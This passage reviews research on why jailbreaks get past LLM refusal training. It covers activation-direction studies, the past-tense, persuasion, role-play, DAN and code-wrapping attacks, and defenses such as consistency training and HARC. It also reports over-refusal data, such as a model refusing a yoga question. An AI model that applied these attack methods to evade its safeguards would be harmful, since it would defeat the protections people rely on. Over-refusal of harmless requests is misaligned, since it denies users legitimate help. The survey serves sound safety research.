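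Claude v1.3's response to role-play is better evidence that refusal training can be tied to a prompt's form. The model refused every harmful request set in a role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such prompts, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-plays. Other attacks still worked, and at least one of the 28 tested succeeded on each of the 32 harmful requests. Training had apparently taught Claude to refuse role-play prompts without making it much better at recognizing harmful requests.

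Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. They used both explanations to design attacks that worked, but the attacks may have worked for other reasons.

The same problem affects *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026), which tested combinations of known jailbreak techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and a combination of three succeeded in five. Shida and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together. Developers would struggle to train on every combination, since even seven techniques give 120 combinations of two or more.

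The published breakdown gives a result for only one technique by itself, so it does not show that all three were weak alone. The best pair did as well as all three together. Shida and colleagues attribute the effect to overload, meaning that the extra tasks leave the model with too little capacity to judge safety, but they did not test whether equally demanding tasks unrelated to the attack had the same effect. Two of the techniques also gave the request a respectable purpose, so a similar rise would be expected if the cause were competing objectives or a charitable reading.

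### What a direction is

Choosing between these accounts requires evidence about what the model computes between the prompt and the answer. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers look for a direction in that space along which harmful and harmless prompts differ.

The usual method subtracts one average from another. Suppose that a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is

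r = (5, 2) − (1, −1) = (4, 3).

This arrow has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). To see how far a new prompt lies along it, multiply each activation by the matching number and add the results. A prompt with activations (6, 2) gets a reading of

0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.0.

The average for harmful prompts has a reading of 5.2 and the average for harmless prompts has a reading of 0.2, so the new prompt resembles the harmful ones. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

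A reading only shows that a prompt's activations resemble those of other prompts. To test whether the direction affects behavior, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Erasing the direction from the new prompt's activations subtracts 6.0 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (1.2, −1.6), with a reading of zero. Adding r to the harmless average moves it to (5, 2), the harmful average.

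Researchers also compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so activations can move along one without moving along the other.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions at every layer, using the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each model, they kept the one direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

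Erasing that direction made the models answer many of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal as well as accompanying it. Removing it permanently had little effect on most tests of general ability, which suggests that refusal is fairly separate from the models' other abilities.

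Refusal did not always depend entirely on this direction. After the permanent change, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of requests in another collection, but to only 23% when the system prompt included safety rules.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how one of the machine-optimized nonsense strings affected the smallest Qwen model. With the string attached, 128 harmful requests had refusal readings close to those of harmless ones, whereas a random string of the same length left the readings high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The analysis is detailed but covers only one string on one small model.

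The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. If a reworded request produces a low reading along this direction, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so without moving toward a refusal.

### Jailbreaks that lower the harm reading

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether jailbreaks hide a request's harmfulness from the model. They used 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, on four open models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. To find a harmfulness direction, they compared harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words and sentence structure, which makes the direction less likely to reflect vocabulary alone.

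On most of the models, successful jailbreaks had lower harm readings at the end of the prompt than the same requests without a jailbreak. On MPT 7B, the drop was much smaller overall. The size of the drop did not match the attack's success rate. One attack, which placed the harmful request among several harmless writing tasks in verse and prose, lowered the reading about as much as any other but succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. A persona attack barely lowered the reading on Qwen1.5 but succeeded on 97% of requests.

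Ball and colleagues call their evidence on harmfulness correlational. They also made their main measurement at the point where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal signal, so some of the drop in measured harmfulness may have been a loss of refusal. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the results were similar but generally weaker.

In another experiment, Ball and colleagues computed the average change each type of jailbreak made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other types of jailbreak that had previously worked. For every type they used, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on average, and usually to below 5%. Subtracting a random direction left it between 57% and 71%. They infer that different jailbreaks share a component.

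However, that component may be little more than the missing refusal signal. If two attacks both suppress refusal, undoing the effect of one should help against the other, even if one disguised the harm and the other strengthened the model's tendency to comply. The transfer between attacks is therefore weak evidence about why refusal failed.

### Separate signs of harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish how models encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal. They took readings inside Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn.

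Models sometimes answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and sometimes refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues used these mistakes to test what a model's internal state tracks at two points in the input. When a model answered a harmful request, its state at the end of the instruction still resembled its state for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt it resembled its state for requests the model had accepted. The earlier state therefore tracked harmfulness, and the later one tracked the model's decision. They reported that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

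They tested the difference by asking the model whether a user's request could cause harm and allowing it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

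That last result is odd if the direction represents a decision to decline, because the model said the request was harmless. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the work. The researchers replied that the direction seems mostly to produce words associated with refusal. The test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that models have a general concept of declining to answer.

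With jailbreak prompts, the refusal reading fell overall, while the harm reading stayed high for some types. Persuasion was one of the clearest examples. A classifier based on Qwen2's own harm reading flagged 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model, so Qwen2's activations still marked most of these prompts as harmful even though it answered them. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, flagged 18% of the same prompts.

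The surface-word account probably doesn't fully explain this. The harm reading may respond partly to words, but if those words were enough to raise it and the model still complied, refusal cannot depend on them alone.

### Harm that appears only in the answer

The readings so far came from the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also took readings while the model wrote its answer. They mainly studied Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, but found the same arrangement of directions in five model families. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions, then studied three kinds of successful jailbreak: PAIR; DAN, which tells the model to play a character without rules; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code. The table gives the results for Llama.

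| Attack | Harm reading from the prompt | Refusal reading from the prompt | Both readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN best fits the competing-objectives explanation, because the harm reading stayed high while the refusal reading fell. With CodeAttack, both readings were close to those for a harmless prompt, as expected if the model had not detected the harm.

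PAIR is harder to explain because its jailbreaks succeeded even though the refusal reading was high. Chua and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which does not match their result for PAIR. The refusal reading alone evidently does not determine whether the model refuses, at least at the layer they examined.

For all three attacks, harm readings rose once the model was writing the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its answer. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that a model strongly tends to continue an answer it has begun. But the readings may have risen simply because the harmful text was already in the model's context, since activations that respond to such text would rise whoever had written it. The result does not show that the model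 recognized the harm before it started writing.

The same group used these findings to design a training method that ties the two directions together.

### Evidence that blunt wording counts as harm

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) is the study most favorable to the surface-word account. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, stating the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Language models and two human annotators checked that the versions kept the same intent. Karne then tested each version eight times on Gemma-4-31B, a recent open model from Google. The model answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

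The harm reading inside Gemma fell as requests became less blunt. Karne measured it in standard deviations, based on how much the readings of harmless prompts vary. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above the harmless prompts, depending on the wording, and those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 above. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the reading dropped by 3.8 standard deviations. The refusal reading showed the same pattern.

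Karne had the answers graded against the original request, and for 86% of those 344 requests, two graders both found at least one answer harmful. A defender of the change-of-meaning account could argue that an indirect request is simply milder, but these grades count against that. Gemma may still have treated indirect wording as a sign of a more innocent user, but if so, this made little difference to the harmful content it provided.

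Karne did not change Gemma's activations, so the evidence from that model is correlational. Karne did intervene on Qwen3Guard, a separate model that filters prompts. Karne found the direction that distinguishes blunt from indirect wording in harmless requests, then added it to the guard's activations for harmful requests that Gemma had answered. The share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 96%, while adding a random direction had almost no effect. The guard was evidently treating bluntness itself as a sign of danger. It is a reasonable but unproven guess that Gemma does the same.

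Gemma could often detect a harmful aim that the user had only implied, so surface wording does not fully explain these results. It refused 307 of the indirect requests on all eight tries, and their average harm reading was still about three units above that of the harmless prompts.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared plain prompts with versions phrased as questions and versions that then reaffirmed the original commitment. From 108 matched sets, it selected 13 in which the model refused the plain prompt but not the other two versions. After the reaffirmation, the model's activations still differed from those for the plain prompt, and correcting the difference restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. Turning a request into a question can apparently affect refusal in a way that restating the commitment does not undo. Because the cases were selected for this mismatch, they cannot be used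 to estimate how common it is.

### How far to trust the readings

Every direction in these studies depends on the prompts researchers used to find it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 32 prompts that Gemma-2 9B had declined, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. The direction from the new prompts also produced a different kind of refusal. After one such change, the model declined because it could not act in the real world, rather than because the request was harmful. Removing openly harmful terms from a prompt also changed the reason the model gave.

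Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness direction based mostly on requests about weapons might therefore give a low reading for a request about fraud, even if the model represented the fraud in some other way.

The risk is greatest for encoded requests. Chua and colleagues found their directions with ordinary prompts, then applied them to encoded ones. The low readings may mean that Llama did not represent the harm, or that it represented the harm along a direction they had not measured. They suggest including encoded attacks when finding the directions, but have not yet studied this systematically.

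*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content had largely formed by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees. But the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest precursor in the pretrained model, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. This supports one premise of mismatched generalization, that a model's understanding comes mostly from pretraining, while refusal is added later and is narrower.

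Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs. OLMo-3's moral judgments drew on a broad range of moral content, but its refusals used little of that content beyond a single signal of harm. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly, so a finding about what triggers refusal in one model family may not hold in another.

Most of the detailed work used models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had 72 billion. None of the studies covers the leading closed models of 2026, because these measurements require access to a model's activations. Those models also reason at length before answering, and Reblitz-Richardson found that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning could push it to either refuse or comply.

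### Which explanation fits which rewording

The evidence suggests that past-tense requests succeed because their wording is softer and models read them charitably. None of these studies took measurements inside models for past-tense requests, but Karne's indirect requests are probably the closest comparison, since both avoid a blunt demand. The surface-word account also fits the lower success of past-tense requests for abusive or sexual text, but it doesn't explain why the o1 models sometimes noted the possible harm and answered anyway.

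Fiction probably works in more than one way. The high harm reading and low refusal reading for DAN suggest that a role can make a model comply despite the harm. But DAN is a persona with instructions to ignore the rules, which puts more direct pressure on the model than a nested story does. GPT-4 wrote the nested stories but left out the harmful instructions, which better fits the explanation that fiction really changes what the request means. Verse seems to work more through vocabulary, since restoring the explicit terms made the answers to Icaro Lab's poems safer.

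Persuasion provides the strongest evidence for competing objectives, because most of the persuasive prompts that worked on Qwen2 still had high harm readings. The result for PAIR on Llama is evidence against this explanation, because the harm reading was low before the answer. The two studies used different prompts and models, and a persuasive rewrite may both soften the request and add reasons to grant it. An experiment that kept the request's wording and changed only the reasons would separate these effects. High harm readings don't prove that helpfulness outweighed safety, because the model could have detected the danger but taken the user's stated purpose as evidence of good intentions.

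Mismatched generalization is the best-supported explanation for the ASCII art attacks, because GPT-3.5 refused only slightly more often after learning to read the drawings, although this evidence is only behavioral. A surface-word account could explain why a prompt without the alarming word gets through, but it doesn't explain as well why a model would spell the word out in plain letters and carry on, as GPT-4 did with "counterfeit". Readings from inside a model just before and after it spells out the hidden word would show whether the harm signal appears then and whether any refusal signal follows, but none of these studies took them.

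## Retraining and filtering experiments

Most of the measurements taken inside models are correlational, so they don't show which difference between two wordings matters. Researchers can also change one thing about a model's training or input. If a rewording then stops working, they learn something about why it worked.

### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly split their 100 harmful requests in half. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of one half with the same one-line refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations. They then attacked the new models with past-tense versions of the other half, again allowing 20 tries per request. Every mix had the same 394 refusals, so a mix with 2% refusals had about 19,300 ordinary conversations, and a mix with 30% had about 900.

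| Refusals in the mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The original model's 74% was apparently measured on all 100 requests rather than the 50 held back for testing, but the drop to zero is too large for that difference to matter.

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had never seen, so it learned more than a list of specific requests. In the 2% mix, attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three. Given examples, GPT-3.5 could evidently distinguish most harmful past-tense questions from harmless requests. This fits mismatched generalization and means developers can close such a gap with little effort once they know about it.

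The experiment gives little evidence of how well retraining works against rewordings the developers don't know about. GPT-3.5 wrote the test questions in the same way as the training questions, and the researchers did not try the retrained models on the future tense, fiction or persuasion. The over-refusal test used 100 harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic, but the paper reports no separate test of harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse any question about how people used to commit crimes would have stopped the attack completely, but it would also have refused to tell a historian how smugglers avoided customs officers.

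The stock refusal may have added to the over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four small models on 256 safety examples, varying only how the refusals were written. Llama-3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest when the training refusals opened with a standard apology and then explained the problem. It answered 71% when they gave only the explanation, and 80% when the explanation named the requested action. Removing the apology barely changed average compliance with four collections of jailbreak-style prompts (21% to 20%), although compliance with one set of openly malicious requests rose from 2% to 6%.

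Kim and Kim infer that a formulaic apology teaches a model to associate refusal with superficial features of the prompt. If so, developers could reduce some of the model's dependence on surface words by changing how they write refusals, without collecting new harmful requests.

### Rewriting the prompt before the model sees it

A developer can also alter the prompt instead of the model. The paper on the 40-technique persuasion attack tested several such defenses against its own prompts, and ArtPrompt did the same for ASCII art. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack still worked. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness marked out of 10.

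| Defense | Persuasion on GPT-4 | ASCII art, average of five models | GPT-4 usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 60% | 39% | 7.99 |
| Split words into unusual pieces | 76% | 52% | 8.75 |
| Block improbable text | – | 50% | – |
| Test with random deletions | 80% | – | – |
| Tell the model to resist persuasion | 38% | – | 8.85 |
| Summarize the prompt (untrained) | 46% | – | 6.51 |
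| Summarize the prompt (trained) | 2% | – | 6.65 |

Paraphrasing a prompt is only a partial defense against persuasion because a good paraphrase preserves the prompt's meaning, including its persuasive reasons. In one published example, the paraphrase kept an emotional appeal almost sentence for sentence, and GPT-4 still answered. Paraphrasing can ruin the drawing in an ASCII art prompt, but the attack's success rate fell only on some models. It dropped from 52% to 8% on Claude 2 and rose slightly on GPT-4 and Llama-2.

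Filters for odd text usually measure perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens, this is

exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)),

so if a language model gave every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. The filter's threshold has to be high enough to let through the typos, code and lists that honest users write. A persuasive prompt written by a language model is smoother than most of that, and the persuasion researchers left perplexity filters out of their tests for this reason. Past-tense questions and ordinary stories would get through just as easily. ASCII art looks strange to a person, but the filter lowered its success rate by only two points, probably because a drawing repeats a few characters and is therefore easy to predict.

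Random deletions disable machine-optimized strings, but an argument with some words missing still makes the same case.

The persuasion researchers also designed defenses against their own attack. The best was a summarizer that reduced each prompt to its core request before it reached the target model. They trained it on pairs of plain and persuasive requests, adding ordinary prompts so that it would not turn harmless prompts into harmful requests. It cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 94% to 4% on GPT-3.5. It also cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 54% to 6%.

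The same models, without retraining, refused nearly all the requests once the added material was removed, which is good evidence that the material caused the jailbreaks. The result doesn't show why the material worked, because a summary both removes the reasons for complying and restores the blunt wording. It is consistent with both competing objectives and dependence on surface words.

The summarizer also makes the model less useful because it shortens everyone's prompts, discarding a real locksmith's explanation along with a burglar's. Telling the model to resist persuasion barely affected its usefulness, but the attack still worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4.

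### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a model a plain harmful request, recorded its refusal, and trained it to give the same reply when the request came inside a jailbreak. The training calculation is the same as in ordinary refusal training, except that the target answers are the model's own. For each model, they used 830 to 1,330 cases in which it had refused the plain request but answered the disguised one.

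On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one collection of jailbreaks and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The share of harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest and from 98.1% to 73.1% on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The training data contained no harmless requests in that style, so it did little to teach the model that a role-play can be harmless.

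That drawback isn't inevitable. On Gemma 3 27B, the same method cut the attack success rate from 76.4% to 11.0% without changing the XSTest result, though the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts the model answered fell by about eight points. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal, and they expect that adding suitable harmless examples would help. They also tried training the model to keep its activations the same with and without the wrapping. On Gemini, this preserved most answers to the harmless jailbreak-style prompts (95.2%) but left the attack success rate at 52.2% on the first collection.

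The method assumes that the framing around a request is irrelevant. As an example of the problem, the paper's introduction describes a model that refuses to help build a bomb but will write realistic fiction about building one. This is a problem if the story contains working instructions, but a perfectly consistent model would also refuse a novelist whose scene doesn't need them.

It remains uncertain how well consistency training carries over to new jailbreak formats. Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks without separating the results. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 requests and tested on 100 different ones, but all were in the same jailbreak format. The past-tense experiment also tested new requests in the format used for training.

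*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) took a less direct approach, training models on trick questions. This made them more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings, and more so when ordinary safety training followed. The original weakness may therefore come partly from a habit of taking any question at face value. But over-refusal rose here as well. The paper theorizes that the benefit depends on how much the surface changes in the trick questions overlap with those in the attacks.

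### Connecting recognition of harm to refusal

If some jailbreaks work because a model detects the harm and fails to refuse, then strengthening that connection should stop them. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to do this. Let h and r be the cosines between the model's activations and its harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, training minimizes

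max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r),

which reaches zero only when both readings are at least m. For a harmless prompt it minimizes max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes both readings down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognizes the harm only once it has begun to write. Two further terms train it on explicit refusals and hold it close to its old behavior on harmless prompts.

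The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B alongside those from plain fine-tuning on the same data. The last two rows show the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Nested stories | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
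| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Over-refusal, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% |

HARC nearly eliminated the persuasion and nested-story attacks but only slightly reduced the code attack's success. Llama had shown almost no signal of harm or refusal when it read the code prompt, and Chua and colleagues explain that their method can only amplify a signal the model already has. This supports the view that models fail against persuasion and encoding for different reasons.

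However, the result does not show that a broken connection was the cause, because plain fine-tuning stopped persuasion attacks almost as well without touching the two directions. HARC's clearest advantage over plain fine-tuning is its low over-refusal, but that may be partly due to its term for preserving old behavior on harmless prompts, which the plain version lacked.

In a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, HARC reduced the success rate of the three attacks in ordinary language to below 1%, and that of the code attack from 68.8% to 24.2%. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked, but they found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo it with a little further training.

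### Reasoning about policy before answering

Large developers increasingly train models to reason about their safety rules before replying. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, a model receives a request and the written policy, then produces its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains on the rest, with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the relevant rules itself. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, but o1 still answered many past-tense questions after noting that they might be harmful.

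In that case, the rules may have been as much at fault as the reasoning. OpenAI's older policy depended on whether a prompt sought advice for wrongdoing, which a question about history arguably does not. Yuan and colleagues explain that the policy for GPT-5 depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview, and a request for a historical account of a bomb recipe counts as ambiguous even if it sounds innocent. GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

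Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, 90% against 85%, though the two differ in many other ways. In a separate biology test, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

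The main tests used prompts from real ChatGPT users and show that grading the answer can make a model both safer and more useful. They did not pair different wordings of the same request, so they don't measure how consistently the model treats reworded requests.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained in a similar way and gives more detail about the trade-offs. During reinforcement learning, the judge received the intent behind each jailbreak along with the disguised prompt, so the reward did not depend on the judge having to infer the intent. This stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and reduced answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage, which combined the safety-trained model with a more capable one, reversed much of both changes.

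In an early trial, Reflection AI used the same data and method on models of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger model refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests, in relative terms, and did 3.1% worse on harmful ones. Some over-refusal therefore seems to come from a model's limited ability to tell similar requests apart, and more safety examples alone may not fix that.

### Checking the question and the answer

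A separate filter on the answer could help catch reworded requests. The past tense can make a question look innocent, but working instructions in the reply look much the same however the question was phrased. The filters in front of the o1 models checked only the input, and past-tense questions got past them far more often than direct ones.

Two checks help most when they miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second check adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that two outside classifiers made more similar mistakes than an outside classifier and their linear probe, which reads the protected model's activations. Anthropic's final system therefore averages the probe's score with the classifier's when the probe flags an exchange as suspicious.

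Determined users can still find prompts that evade classifiers, so Anthropic measured how hard it was to find them. It paid testers to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system, which checked prompts and replies separately. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, after about 1,700 hours of testing.

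One discovery is too few to show much. At the older system's rate, about four would be expected in that many attempts, and one or none would still turn up roughly 12% of the time. Pooling the three successive systems that read the reply together with the prompt gives better evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, although Anthropic changed the questions and the payments along the way. No tester found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions in even half the usual detail. Experts outside the paid program did find such methods for one of that system's predecessors, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

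These results apply only to weapons of mass destruction. The system did not cover fraud and other everyday crimes, on which past-tense questions and persuasion worked especially well.

### The cost to historians, novelists and researchers

A defense can always reach a low attack success rate by refusing more prompts. One method that Chua and colleagues compared with HARC cut average attack success on Qwen-2.5 7B to 1.9%, but it also refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests.

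The harm to honest users depends heavily on who they are. Anthropic's final filter flagged only one in 2,000 ordinary exchanges, too few for most people to notice. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe, tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the outside classifiers did. A virologist could easily be flagged many times more often than the average user.

For Beam, Reflection AI had people write conversations in 15 areas of harm and sorted the requests into four levels.

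| Type of request | Answered | Refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 87.7% | – |
| Harmless but sensitive | 70.8% | – |
| Harmful with an innocent framing | – | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | – | 94.7% |

Requests from historians, novelists and safety researchers would often fall in the second row, where Beam failed to answer nearly three in ten. The test prompts are not typical of what users send. Every multi-turn conversation contained at least one harmful request, which may have made Beam more likely to refuse the harmless ones around it. The scoring was also strict, counting a harmless request as refused if it received only safety advice, and a harmful one as answered even if the answer was vague and useless. Reflection AI used the same test suite to guide Beam's development, so outside tests might produce less favorable figures.

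None of these papers measured over-refusal on real questions from historians or drafts from novelists. XSTest mostly checks whether a model refuses harmless prompts because they contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The harmless jailbreak-style prompts on which Gemini lost 25 points resemble fiction more closely, but there were only 105 of them.

Partial answers in the style of GPT-5 would probably suit many novelists, and a historian who wants to know why a type of forgery spread. They would be much less useful to a toxicologist who needs the exact dose, or to a security researcher who has to reproduce a flaw to fix it.

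## How success is counted and what the counts leave out

Researchers usually report the effect of an attack or defense as a change in the attack success rate. That rate depends on who judges the answers, how many tries the attack gets, and whether the reworded request still asks for the same thing. Papers make these choices differently, so a rate of 70% in one paper can be weaker evidence of danger than 40% in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates often cannot support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because they measure different things or measure the same thing badly.

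### Three judges for the same answers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the past-tense attack's success rate on GPT-4o as 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 73% with a keyword rule and 65% with Llama-3 70B.

Each judge applied a different test. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines and carried out the original request. Llama-3 70B labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe", and was told to use "unsafe" only for harmful content that gave specific details. The keyword rule counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases.

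The keyword rule ignores whether an answer is useful, but it doesn't always give the highest success rate. It did on direct requests to GPT-4o mini, with 34% compared with 1% when GPT-4 was the judge. On GPT-4o's answers to past-tense requests, however, it found fewer successes than GPT-4 did. So for at least 15 requests, GPT-4 judged an answer harmful that the rule classified as a refusal, presumably because the answer included an apology or a warning.

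The choice of judge also changed which model looked weakest. With GPT-4 as judge, past-tense attacks had their highest success rate against R2D2 (98%). With Llama-3 70B as judge, that rate fell to 56%, below the rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

### Scoring how useful an answer is

A yes-or-no judge has to draw a line somewhere between a vague answer and a complete one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a graded score instead. A grader model reads the original request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

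(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model explains how to open a lock, and the grader gives the answer 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing. These become 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5. An answer with no information that would help the user counts as a refusal, so a model that agrees enthusiastically and then explains nothing scores zero.

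Souly and colleagues also assembled 313 requests with checkable answers, because they found the older collections poor. In AdvBench, for example, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, which gives extra weight to an attack that works on that subject. For their own set, they chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easier to grade, but an attack can then score high without getting anything from the model that a search engine would not provide.

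To test the score, five paid raters judged 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models, and their ratings were compared with those of automated judges. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means the automated judge rated jailbreaks as more effective than people did.

| Judging method | Average bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people found at least partly harmful |
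|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| PAIR's judging instructions | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave GPT-4 the instructions in the second row, so their 88% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

StrongREJECT's advantage comes mostly from recognizing harmless answers. On answers that people found at least partly harmful, its average error was only slightly smaller than that of PAIR's instructions. It corrects success counts inflated by empty answers, but is not much better at telling a fairly harmful answer from a very harmful one.

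### How often the judges are wrong

For JailMeter, Huang and colleagues built a harder test. They collected GPT-4o mini's answers to the 11 jailbreaks from their retest of newer models, threw out obvious refusals, and labeled 330 of the rest by hand. They again counted an answer as a success only if it fully answered the original question. On a sample of 100, three annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

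The judging method from the past-tense paper was right on 69% of these answers. Of the answers it marked as successes, 40% were real successes (its precision), and it found 75% of all the real ones (its recall). These percentages imply that people found 73 successes and the method marked 138, of which 55 were real.

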